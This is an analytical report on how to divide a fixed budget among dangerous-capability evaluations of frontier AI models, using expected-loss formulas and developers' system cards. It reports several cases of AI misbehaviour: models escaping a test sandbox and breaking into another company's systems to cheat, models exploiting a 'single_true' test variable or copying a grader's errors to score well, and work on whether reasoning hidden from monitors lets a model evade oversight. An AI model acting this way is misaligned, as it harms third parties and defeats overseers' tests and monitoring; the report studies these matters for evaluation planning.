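# How to divide a fixed evaluation budget among many dangerous AI capabilities

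## What is being divided and why the division is hard

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon, breaking into a defended network, or running AI research without human direction. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, run these tests before release, and government institutes and outside specialists run more. Each route to severe harm that gets its own test is a threat category. Testers don't have enough money, experts or time to examine every category thoroughly, so someone has to decide how much testing each one gets.

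*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only if it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment is little help to a person without centrifuges but may help a state that already has a nuclear industry more.

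The tests are meant to help a developer decide what to do about a model. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a category at which the developer has said it will act, for example by adding safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the purpose of testing as finding out whether a model has any of the abilities that the developer named in advance. A test has no value for the developer's decision if no possible result would change it.

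### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability test measures what the model can do when someone tries hard to make it perform. Testers often use a version with weakened refusals and give it tools, better prompts or extra training, which is called elicitation. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do of its own accord, such as deceiving its users or breaking a rule to finish a job. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat. The incident involved both capability and propensity, because the models had the skill to break in and did so when nobody had asked them to.

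Safeguard tests measure whether filters, refusals and other controls stop a model from giving harmful help. A good result is evidence about those controls in the configuration tested, as NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) points out, but it does not show whether the underlying model has the capability. Money spent on safeguard testing therefore yields almost no evidence about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

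A model that completes a task has shown it can do it, but one that fails may only have had poor elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give a cybersecurity example in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one team's set-up, and 71% on a single attempt once another team had built better scaffolding (the software and tools around the model). They conclude that tests cannot put an upper limit on what a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the slightly weaker claim that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. NTI says a low score can help rule one out, provided the test was sensitive to the capability and the elicitation was adequate. These positions are closer than they look, because they all depend on how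 likely the test was to detect the capability if the model had it. If testers know that probability, they can work out how strongly a failure counts as evidence that the model lacks the capability, but often they don't know it.

### Four kinds of test and what they use up

A question set, or benchmark, is a fixed list of questions that the model answers, and software usually scores the answers. Running one takes days at most and little money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports usage fees of $85 to $10,926 per model for HELM, a large suite from 2022, and adds that researchers later cut its computation 100-fold or more while nearly preserving the ranking of models. A ranking does not show whether the top model is past a threshold, however. Writing the questions costs more. METR (2026), an evaluation group, puts the cost at about $0.4 million for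 one virology set and $2.9 million for a broader biology set. Developers could take reassurance from the scores while models did worse than human experts. Models now beat the experts on most of the biology sets, so a high score no longer separates a safe model from a dangerous one.

Agent tasks give the model a goal, a computer and tools, and let it work through many steps. The main expense is computation. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. No model that AISI tested could finish its simulated 20-hour network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a smaller token budget, the cap on text per attempt, would have recorded a failure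 and learned little from it. Repeating a test multiplies the cost. Hugging Face puts one pass through PaperBench, in which an agent replicates 20 research papers, at about $9,500, and eight passes at over $75,000. Realistic tasks can also be expensive to build. The head of one testing company told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a single unpublished software vulnerability, the raw material for a hard cyber test, sells for $50,000 to $100,000.

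In expert red teaming, specialists act as attackers and adapt to the model's answers. Since each prompt depends on the answers before it, the whole exercise counts as one trial. It takes expert hours, which are hard to buy at short notice. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that assessments combining automated tests, manual probing and expert review take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red teams stop as soon as harmful content appears and rarely check what the same people could have done with a search engine.

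Uplift trials supply that comparison by measuring how well people do a task with and without the model. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or almost 24,000 participant-hours at full attendance. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core steps for producing a virus, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, plus more than a year's work for a team of four, and notes that developers launched four frontier models during the trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) needed no laboratory because its 57 novices did written and coding tasks on computers, but it leaves out the hands-on work, where many novices in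 the laboratory trial got stuck.

Testers often have much less time than that. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and that they share a single rate-limited connection with other testers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes limited access and little time as common in outside testing.

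### The problem in symbols

This example uses a single category, autonomous cyberattack, and invented round numbers. A trial is one independent attempt to get the model to show the capability. A dangerous result is a trial in which the model shows it, and a clean result is a test that ends without a dangerous result.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| π | probability, before testing, that the model has crossed the threshold | 10% |
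| q | chance that one trial gives a dangerous result if the model has crossed | 20% |
| S | expected harm of releasing a model past the threshold without extra safeguards | $100 million |
| K | cost of adding the safeguards, needed or not | $4 million |
| c | price of one trial | $20,000 |
| n | number of trials | to choose |

If the developer runs no tests, releasing without safeguards has an expected loss of πS, or $10 million, so it does better to pay the $4 million for safeguards. Suppose instead that it runs ten trials and adds safeguards only if at least one gives a dangerous result. Assume that a model below the threshold never gives a dangerous result and that the safeguards work completely. A model past the threshold gives no dangerous result in ten trials with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 0.107. The expected loss is then 0.1 × (0.107 × $100 million + 0.893 × $4 million), or $1.43 million.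 The trials cost $200,000 and reduce the expected loss by about $2.57 million compared with always adding safeguards.

The *prior* is the probability a planner gives to the dangerous possibility before seeing results, here 10%. It may be based on earlier models, forecasts or judgement, but it applies to this one model.

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable a result is if the model has crossed the threshold, divided by how probable it is if the model has not. For ten clean trials, the ratio is 0.107 divided by 1. A ratio near 1 means the result provides almost no evidence either way.

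The *posterior* is the probability after the results are in. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here, prior odds of 1 to 9 times a likelihood ratio of 0.107 give posterior odds of about 0.012, which is a probability of about 1.2%.

A *confidence bound* is a limit on an unknown rate, calculated by a procedure that is rarely wrong, say one time in twenty. If ten trials produce no dangerous results, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous results per trial is about 26%, because a model with a higher rate would produce ten clean trials less than 5% of the time. The bound uses no prior and is not the probability that the model is dangerous.

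Four trials would have been worthless in this example, which matters for dividing money. After four clean trials the posterior is still 4.4%, so release without safeguards still has an expected loss of $4.4 million, and the developer pays for safeguards just as it would have without testing. The fifth clean trial changes the decision. The decision changes when the likelihood ratio falls to the required evidence, τ = K(1 − π) / (π(S − K)), which is 0.375 here.

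With several categories, each with its own subscript i, the problem is to choose the numbers of trials that make the total expected loss as small as possible within a budget B:

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \ldots}\ \sum_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i n_i \le B$$

$$L_i(n) = \min\left\{K_i,\ \ \pi_i\left[(1-q_i)^{n} S_i + \left(1-(1-q_i)^{n}\right)K_i\right]\right\}$$

The first term in the braces is the loss from adding safeguards regardless of the test result, and the second is the loss from acting on that result. The formula assumes that S is larger than K, which matches the view of Vaccaro and colleagues that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

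*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) studies a closely related problem for customer-service agents. It divides a fixed number of trials among scenarios to find as many failures as possible, weighting each by an impact score separate from its likelihood. Its objective gives credit for each repeat failure in the same scenario. A release decision may need only one dangerous result, so the best way to divide the budget can differ between the two problems.

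Real budgets fit the formula only loosely. Expert hours and calendar days have their own limits, which money only partly relaxes. The price c is also hard to define. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) separates the cost of developing a test from the cost of running it, and for some tests development costs far more. The laboratory trial cost about $12,400 per participant on average, but METR says most of the cost was fixed and adding another model would be straightforward.

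### Three meanings of "base rate"

"Base rate" can mean the prior π, the rate of dangerous results per trial, or how often people attempt the harm in the world. These quantities belong in different places in the formula.

Biology has published figures for two of them. The 5.2% in the laboratory trial is a rate per participant. For the world as a whole, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and 0.2% after they had seen the trial's results. This figure covers completed disasters, including accidents, rather than attempts, so it helps to estimate S but is not an estimate of π.

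Suppose a planner mixes them up. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median outbreak forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If an outbreak costs $1 trillion, a model that gives this much help adds 0.4% of that to the expected loss, so S is $4 billion. If safeguards cost $50 million and the true prior is 20%, releasing the model without them has an expected loss of $800 million. Safeguards are therefore the obvious default, and a perfect test would be worth up to $40 million, because there is an 80% chance it would show that the $50 million is unnecessary.

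The planner, however, looks up "base rate", finds 0.3%, and enters it as π. This counts the rarity of outbreaks twice, because S already includes it. The expected loss now appears to be $12 million, less than the price of the safeguards, so releasing without them looks like the better choice. No biology test seems worth more than $12 million, and testing money goes to other categories.

Mistaking the rate per trial, q, for π causes a different problem. If q is 5%, ten trials will all fail to show the capability 60% of the time, even when the model is past the threshold. A planner who takes that result to mean the model is probably safe will stop testing when more trials are needed.

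### Why the simple rules tempt and why they are doubtful

Equal shares need no estimates of π or S, which helps when those estimates are mostly guesswork, and nobody can accuse the planner of ignoring a category. But the same sum buys much more evidence in some categories than in others. An amount that pays for many runs of a question set would not start an uplift trial, and spreading the budget thinly can leave every category at the equivalent of four trials in the example above. In Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's smallest test, equal allocation found 25% of the weighted failures that an allocation made with perfect foresight would have found, against 86% for a method that moved trials as results came in. Their agents failed often, though, and a method that learns from failures has less to learn from when dangerous results are rare.

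Dividing the budget by severity puts the most money where a mistake would do the most harm. But severity alone doesn't determine whether a test could change the developer's decision. If a developer will add biological safeguards whatever the results, further tests of biological capabilities cannot lower its expected loss, however terrible a pandemic would be. A planner could reply that people also most regret having guessed about severe categories, and that a developer may drop its stated plan to add safeguards under commercial pressure.

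Dividing the budget by ease of testing buys the most trials per dollar and gives the clearest scores. Ease of testing is also some indication of danger. CSIS observes that training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, and that this is partly why cyber threats have materialised faster than others. But in biology the cheap tests are written, while much of what stops a novice happens in the laboratory. A planner who favours the easiest tests will therefore learn much more about what models know of virology than about whether anyone can use that knowledge.

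## How developers and government institutes divide the work now

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. System cards give the number of questions, tasks, attempts or experts for many of the tests, and sometimes the reason for adding or dropping a test. These counts are only a rough guide to effort, since one exercise with experts can cost more than hundreds of automatically graded questions. But the cards do show which kinds of test each category of capability gets.

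### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers three categories, with capability thresholds called High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or completes the whole engineering cycle without people.

| Category | Automated tests | Work by people | OpenAI's conclusion |
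|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, known threats | 4 question sets, 646 questions | 67 experts answered three of the sets for comparison | Treats Astra as High |
| Biology, new threats | 4 prediction tasks on laboratory data, plus 2 that OpenAI is retiring | A survey of 14 experts informed three of the pass marks | Below Critical |
| Chemistry | No separate test listed | None listed | Follows biology |
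| Cybersecurity | 6 tests, with 1,377 tasks in five of them | Staff supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | 5 tests, with 125 tasks in three of them | None listed | Below High |

The four question sets for known threats cover laboratory troubleshooting, and OpenAI compares the model's results on each with an expert baseline. The largest set has 322 virology questions, and its baseline comes from the scores of 36 virologists recruited by SecureBio. The baseline for a set of 108 questions on published protocols comes from 19 PhD scientists, and the baseline for a set of 156 questions on unpublished protocols comes from 12. The baseline for the last set, which has 60 questions on tacit knowledge, is the experts' most common answer. Astra passed the baseline on three of the four sets, but on one of those three it did so only because OpenAI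 counted refusals as correct answers.

These results could hardly have changed what OpenAI did, because it already treated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in biology and had the safeguards running. But OpenAI says further laboratory uplift studies may overturn the High rating. It also thinks two of the question sets may have become too easy to be useful.

In biology, OpenAI added three tests for the Critical threshold, where the decision is still open. The tests are built on unpublished laboratory data. In one, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptor proteins of 35 mammals. Astra's best score was 0.45, below the pass mark of 0.75, which OpenAI calls preliminary and hard to set.

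The two tests that OpenAI is retiring at this level were flawed rather than too easy. One asked the model to find the working protein among five candidates. Astra scored 0%, but some earlier versions of the model had inferred that there was exactly one right answer from a variable in the test software with "single_true" in its name. The other test used a prediction program to judge whether a DNA design worked, so a model could score well by copying the program's mistakes.

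None of the ten biological and chemical tests is about chemistry. OpenAI says biological threats could be more severe, so it puts biological tests first and uses their results for the whole category. This divides the testing almost entirely by severity. Relying on biology results matters little at the High threshold, where chemical safeguards are on anyway. It is harder to defend at the Critical threshold, even if severity justifies testing biology first, because a model's skill at predicting how viruses enter cells is weak evidence about its skill at designing a new chemical agent.

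Cybersecurity has by far the most tasks. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but it is probably because software can check whether an attack worked. Most of these tasks were poorly suited to showing whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which a model can reach by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting, and OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in its training data. On flaws disclosed after that data ended, Astra's success rate was 31.5%, though ExploitBench counts the best of five attempts and this figure may not.

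Two long exercises were more directly relevant to the threshold. OpenAI's security experts watched Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to break into the official release. It broke into the core of the operating system within 12 hours.

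Irregular, an outside security firm, ran 258 challenges and got less alarming results than OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the largest suite, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular cut off the public internet, while OpenAI allowed web access and up to 64 helper agents. The published results don't show which of these differences, if either, affected the outcome. Still, a developer with only Irregular's results could reasonably have placed Astra below Critical, while two deep exercises gave evidence for a Critical rating.

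OpenAI used five automated tests for AI self-improvement. The most realistic one uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, which was below the threshold for High. Another test gives the model one processor and five hours to improve a small language model, half the time allowed in the original version. Halving the limit presumably saves money, but it also makes a failure weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability. OpenAI reports no outside test in this category.

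### Anthropic's mix of people and automated tests

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same month. The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards. Anthropic relied on people for the hardest judgement in biology, ran large automated tests in cybersecurity, and dropped most of its old tests for automated AI research.

| Category | Automated tests | Work by people | Anthropic's conclusion |
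|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | 2 long virology tasks, 1 virology question set, 1 DNA-design test on 10 pathogens | Red teams of experts and non-experts | Treats the model as past the threshold |
| New biological and chemical weapons | RNA design, 8 attempts; virus-shell prediction, 40 attempts | The same red teams; planning exercise with 5 biologists | Below the threshold |
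| Cybersecurity | 410 runs on ExploitBench, 250 on Firefox, about 830 entry points in other software, 869 ExploitGym tasks | None listed among the capability tests | Lower of two tiers |
| Automated AI research | Old tests not run; one test on past engineering problems | Staff experience with the model; METR | Below the threshold |

The red teams rated how much the model helped on a scale from 0, no better than a textbook or simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic at least collected separate evidence on chemistry, but the ratings were so few and so far apart that it learned little about how much the model helps in that field.

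In the planning exercise, five biologists each worked with a language-model specialist for up to 16 hours. Each team planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered fungus, a harmless task that needs some of the same skills as a harmful one. The two teams with a plant-disease specialist scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. One team with a general microbiologist beat a team with a plant-disease specialist on every measure.

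The automated tests for new weapons took substantial computing time. In the virus-shell test, the model tried to predict which altered shells would assemble correctly. It had eight attempts under each of five conditions, and each attempt could run for up to 24 hours on a processor, for a maximum of 960 processor-hours. The RNA test has a better human comparison than most, because 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology had taken it since 2018. Mythos 5.1 passed a threshold on both tests and matched the best humans on the RNA test.

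Although the model scored well on the automated tests, Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold, mainly because the expert red teams found that it produced few new ideas, planned too optimistically and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic calls the automated tests necessary but not sufficient for the decision. If the model had scored badly on them, Anthropic might have saved money by skipping the red teams.

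Anthropic also acted on results that fell short of a threshold. Mythos 5.1 produced a working Firefox exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, but Anthropic placed it in the lower of its two cyber tiers because it had not seen the model develop new kinds of attack. It still added safeguards, citing the strong results. In biology, it also restricted some research uses that it allows on weaker models. The simple formula for the value of a test treats safeguards as either on or off. Developers can add them by degrees, so a result far below the threshold may still affect which safeguards they use.

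In automated AI research, Anthropic has moved furthest from formal tests. Recent models beat the best human results on many of its old automated tasks, so it did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. It relied mostly on its staff's experience with the model, and judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. It also used CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the cause of past problems in Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic believes a model that could replace its staff would score at least 85%, and takes Mythos 5.1's result as evidence that it could not. Staff experience takes little extra effort to collect because staff already use the model, but the evidence comes from employees of the company that wants to release it.

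Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new version two months later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from its system card that suggest a larger planning exercise, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. For Mythos 5.1, only nine people had answered when asked whether they could have done the task without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the new teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for another recent Claude model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

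Mowshowitz agrees with the decision that followed but asks what score would have led to a different one. This is a serious gap for anyone planning a budget, because a larger exercise is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision.

### Reasons the companies give for testing less

Anthropic says that it may leave out laborious studies such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is the reasoning behind the value of testing, and applying it depends on how unlikely a change is. The invented figures used earlier for biology were a loss of $4 billion and safeguards costing $50 million. On those figures, a perfect uplift trial at METR's price of $1.9 million would be worth buying unless the chance that the model had crossed the threshold was below about 1 in 2,000. Real trials are far from perfect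 and take months, which are better reasons to skip them than their price.

OpenAI applied a similar rule to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra. It skipped the Critical biology tests because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. The rule depends on the assumption that a model that is worse at laboratory troubleshooting will not be much better at biological design. OpenAI's scores only partly support this assumption. Another relative, GPT-6 Sol, did worse than Astra on the virology questions, 50.6% against 55.8%, but slightly better on two of the four Critical tests. Those differences are small enough to be chance. Skipping the tests looks reasonable here because GPT-5.6 Sol fell well short of most of the Critical marks, so Luna would have needed a large and surprising advantage in design to pass them. It would be riskier if the older model had only just missed the marks.

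Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model than the Mythos line, performed worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test, so Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold for automated AI research. The comparison avoids a separate investigation, but any error in Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5 carries over to Sonnet 5.

Developers also have reason to test less once safeguards are in place. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold if it has already added the necessary protections. This statement covers only discussion, and Anthropic still ran its automated tests for known biological weapons on Mythos 5.1. Still, one could naturally infer that testing shrinks too. Both companies' newest biological tests fit that inference, because they are about new weapons, where it is not yet settled whether the extra safeguards will apply.

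Developers most often say they drop a test because it is saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI retired two cyber tests for this reason, and Anthropic retired one. Developers should drop saturated tests, but saturation isn't evidence that the category has become less dangerous. It usually means that models are improving quickly in that category, so the developer needs a harder test. If none is ready, the category gets less evaluation effort for a reason unrelated to its risk.

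Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was less confident than before that the risk was low, partly because its concrete tests had saturated. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and possibly threefold. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. The estimate is so close to the threshold that better evidence could easily change the decision. Testing one model before release may not provide that evidence, because the estimate describes the whole company's work over time.

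### Testing whether safeguards and training hold

Capability tests share budgets with work on safeguards and on the model's own behaviour. The only large computing figure OpenAI gives is for safeguards. Part of its automated search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or almost 23 years on one GPU. The estimate leaves out the computation used by the attacking models, so the full effort was larger. Four private red-teaming organisations also looked for jailbreaks. To see how Astra behaves when nobody asks it to do harm, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted signs of misconduct.

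OpenAI doesn't say how it weighs this work against capability tests. Its decisions suggest it may have reasoned that, once it had rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, another capability test could add little, while a flaw in the safeguards could do great harm. The simple formula assumes that safeguards work completely. If they may fail, testing them is worth funding in its own right, and the value of that testing rises as the model gets more capable.

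This does not justify taking the money from categories where the threshold is still in doubt, since safeguard tests provide almost no information about capability. A planner who combines safeguard and capability tests into one "safety testing" total could easily miss that a category is getting very little capability testing.

### What outside evaluators can do in the time they get

Britain's AISI tested how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. It ran four tests that did not require the model to act as an agent. In one, Astra could solve mathematics problems about 31 minutes long without writing out its reasoning, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI could not complete its agent tests, so it was less sure whether the model could evade monitors in practice. According to OpenAI, limited testing time reduced the depth of the analysis.

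AISI's remark is about monitoring rather than the capability thresholds, but agent tests of dangerous capabilities also need long runs. Short access probably pushes testers towards tests that finish quickly, though AISI does not say it chose its four for that reason. Access can also be incomplete. AISI had intended to use summaries of Astra's reasoning in its cyber evaluations, but up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

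METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. It ran three tests of research ability, but its main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It concluded that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Reusing the developer's results is sensible in a two-week review, because the developer has already run the tests. But it also meant that METR depended on Anthropic to choose and run most of the tests properly. METR said that it was not verifying whether Anthropic met its own thresholds.

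Other testers got more out of their access. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of Astra trained not to refuse and switched off the filters that normally block biological answers, so SecureBio could spend its time testing what the model can do. It ran question sets and agent tasks and reviewed answers by hand. Astra was the first model it had tested that designed usable proteins within the task's limits on time and computation. Charnock and colleagues complain that outside testers get too little access and too little time. These are separate problems, and a developer can give testers more access without delaying a release.

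Law now has some influence on this work. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under it, Anthropic brings in outside evaluators, whose findings contribute to its risk ratings and launch decisions. The framework also includes the cyber tiers Anthropic used to classify Mythos 5.1, so a planner there has to budget for cyber tests and outside evaluators regardless of any calculation of expected losses.

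## Record the decision, probability, loss and price for each category

Before assigning any money, a planner should fill in one row for each threat category, with the decision that a test could change, the prior π, the loss S, the safeguard cost K, the detection probability q and the price of a trial. The decision comes first because the other entries depend on it. It should be a specific choice, such as whether to filter virology requests from all users, rather than a general task like "assess biological risk". In this example, K covers building and running the filters, turning away legitimate researchers, and any delay to the release.

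S must describe the same choice, so if the filters would prevent only 80% of the harm, S is that 80%. S also depends on how the developer plans to release the model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set the harm from a publicly available model at 1. They multiply it by less than 1 if only vetted customers get access, and sometimes by more than 1 if anyone can download and modify the model. In their cyber example, restrictions would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level before the extra harm fell below $1 billion a year.

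The price and q must refer to the same trial. If a planner enters the price of a whole expert red-teaming exercise, q must be the chance that the whole exercise succeeds. Testers can measure q on a positive control, a model known to have the capability.

### Where one category ends and another begins

A category needs splitting when its parts would lead to different safeguards. Anterola and colleagues find that a novice making a known biological agent fits the lower biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An expert team making a new agent fits the upper thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google DeepMind has no equivalent threshold. The decision about novices may be settled while the one about experts is still open, as in OpenAI's tests of Astra, and a single "biology" row would hide this.

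Two categories belong together when one test informs both and the results would lead to the same safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines attackers, targets and methods into scenarios, then drops those that are unrealistic, historically rare, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. The nine remaining scenarios include separate ones for ransomware against small companies and large ones. Separating the two is useful for modelling harm, but a testing budget probably needs only one row for both.

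If one test informs two decisions, the planner should keep two rows and count the price once. Chemistry and biology may share safeguards but need different tests, so they also need two rows, even if the chemistry tests require no funding while the shared safeguards are in place.

Splitting a category by the stages of an attack is a mistake. Anterola and colleagues describe six stages of a biological attack, from planning to evading detection, and an attacker has to get through all of them, so a single stage has no S of its own. The row should still record which stages the tests cover, because most existing tests concentrate on planning and some of the laboratory work.

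### How a result in one category changes the others

Models that are good at one difficult task tend to be good at others, so the priors are linked. Suppose a new model is equally likely to have high or ordinary general ability. A high-ability model has a 50% chance of having crossed the cyber threshold and, independently, a 50% chance of having crossed the AI research threshold. For an ordinary model, both chances are 10%. The prior in each category is then 30%.

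If a test proves that the model has crossed the cyber threshold, the probability of high ability rises from 50% to 83%, and the prior for AI research rises from 30% to 43%. If testing could establish that the model had not crossed it, the prior for AI research would fall to 24%.

The planner could count the same evidence twice here. If the planner had already set both priors using benchmark scores that revealed the model's general ability, the cyber result in this example should not change the AI research prior. Murray and colleagues use a similar idea within one attack. They account for some of the correlation between steps by tying each step's chance of success to a benchmark score.

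The strength of the link is a matter of judgement, and it can be weak even between neighbouring skills. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis that put Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, while its advantage in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. A strong cyber result should probably move the prior for automated AI research, which also relies on coding, more than the prior for helping novices in a laboratory.

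### Where to get the prior

The previous model's results are the cheapest source for estimating π, but they can mislead badly when the test is pass or fail. Anterola and colleagues collect results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not complete the attack in any of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, released in April, completed it in six of ten. A planner who looked only at Opus 4.6's completions would have set π for Mythos Preview far too low.

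The number of steps completed gave more warning. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 steps, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Trends in partial scores are therefore a better starting point than whether the last model passed. They still don't show where a threshold lies, since GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 steps but completed the attack in only two of ten attempts.

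Forecasters can account for factors that a trend line leaves out, with mixed success. Before the laboratory trial with 153 novices, Parry and colleagues asked people to predict the success rate of the group with AI models. The median forecast was 27%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, had a median of 16%. The groups were small, so the difference is only weak evidence for preferring forecasters to specialists.

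In cybersecurity, by contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that people underestimated scores on the Cybench hacking benchmark partly because they didn't extend existing trends. The same forecasters predicted a score of 88% on a coding benchmark, somewhat above the actual 81%. A planner therefore can't apply a single correction to every forecast.

A reasonable procedure is to start from the trend in partial scores, then ask several people, including some with a track record in forecasting, how far the new model might depart from it. Judging what a score means for an attacker still requires specialists.

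### Where to get the loss

Quantitative risk models mostly help with S. They take a capability as given and estimate how much harm it would add. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research non-profit GovAI, does this for individuals or very small groups who start an epidemic. The model combines six quantities:

- how many people there are at each level of training
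- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- how many would be caught or stopped
- how many would try in a given year
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people would then die

The table compares this model with other recent estimates. The percentages are yearly chances of a disaster in the world, so none of them is π.

| Source | Capability assumed | Estimated effect |
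|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 10 percentage points more science graduates can make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI helps plan the attack | Chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%; expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 (90% range 1,200 to 305,000) |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% to 0.6%; 2,000 to 8,000 deaths (550 to 250,000) |
| GovAI's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, median of 46 experts | Several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting | Chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths rises from 0.3% to 1.5% |
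| Parry and colleagues, 77 respondents | 25% of novices succeed in the laboratory with AI, 5% without | Chance of a major outbreak rises from 0.3% to 0.7% |
| Anterola and colleagues | Mythos Preview's cyber ability, available to the public | $67.9 billion a year of extra cybercrime damage |
| GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* | A quarter of moderately skilled attackers can build the exploits that worms need | Chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly triples; expected damage rises two- to fivefold |

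The biological medians are fairly close, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the studies overlap and individual estimates vary widely. Righetti drew on a forecasting survey and had help from the institute that ran Parry and colleagues' study. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

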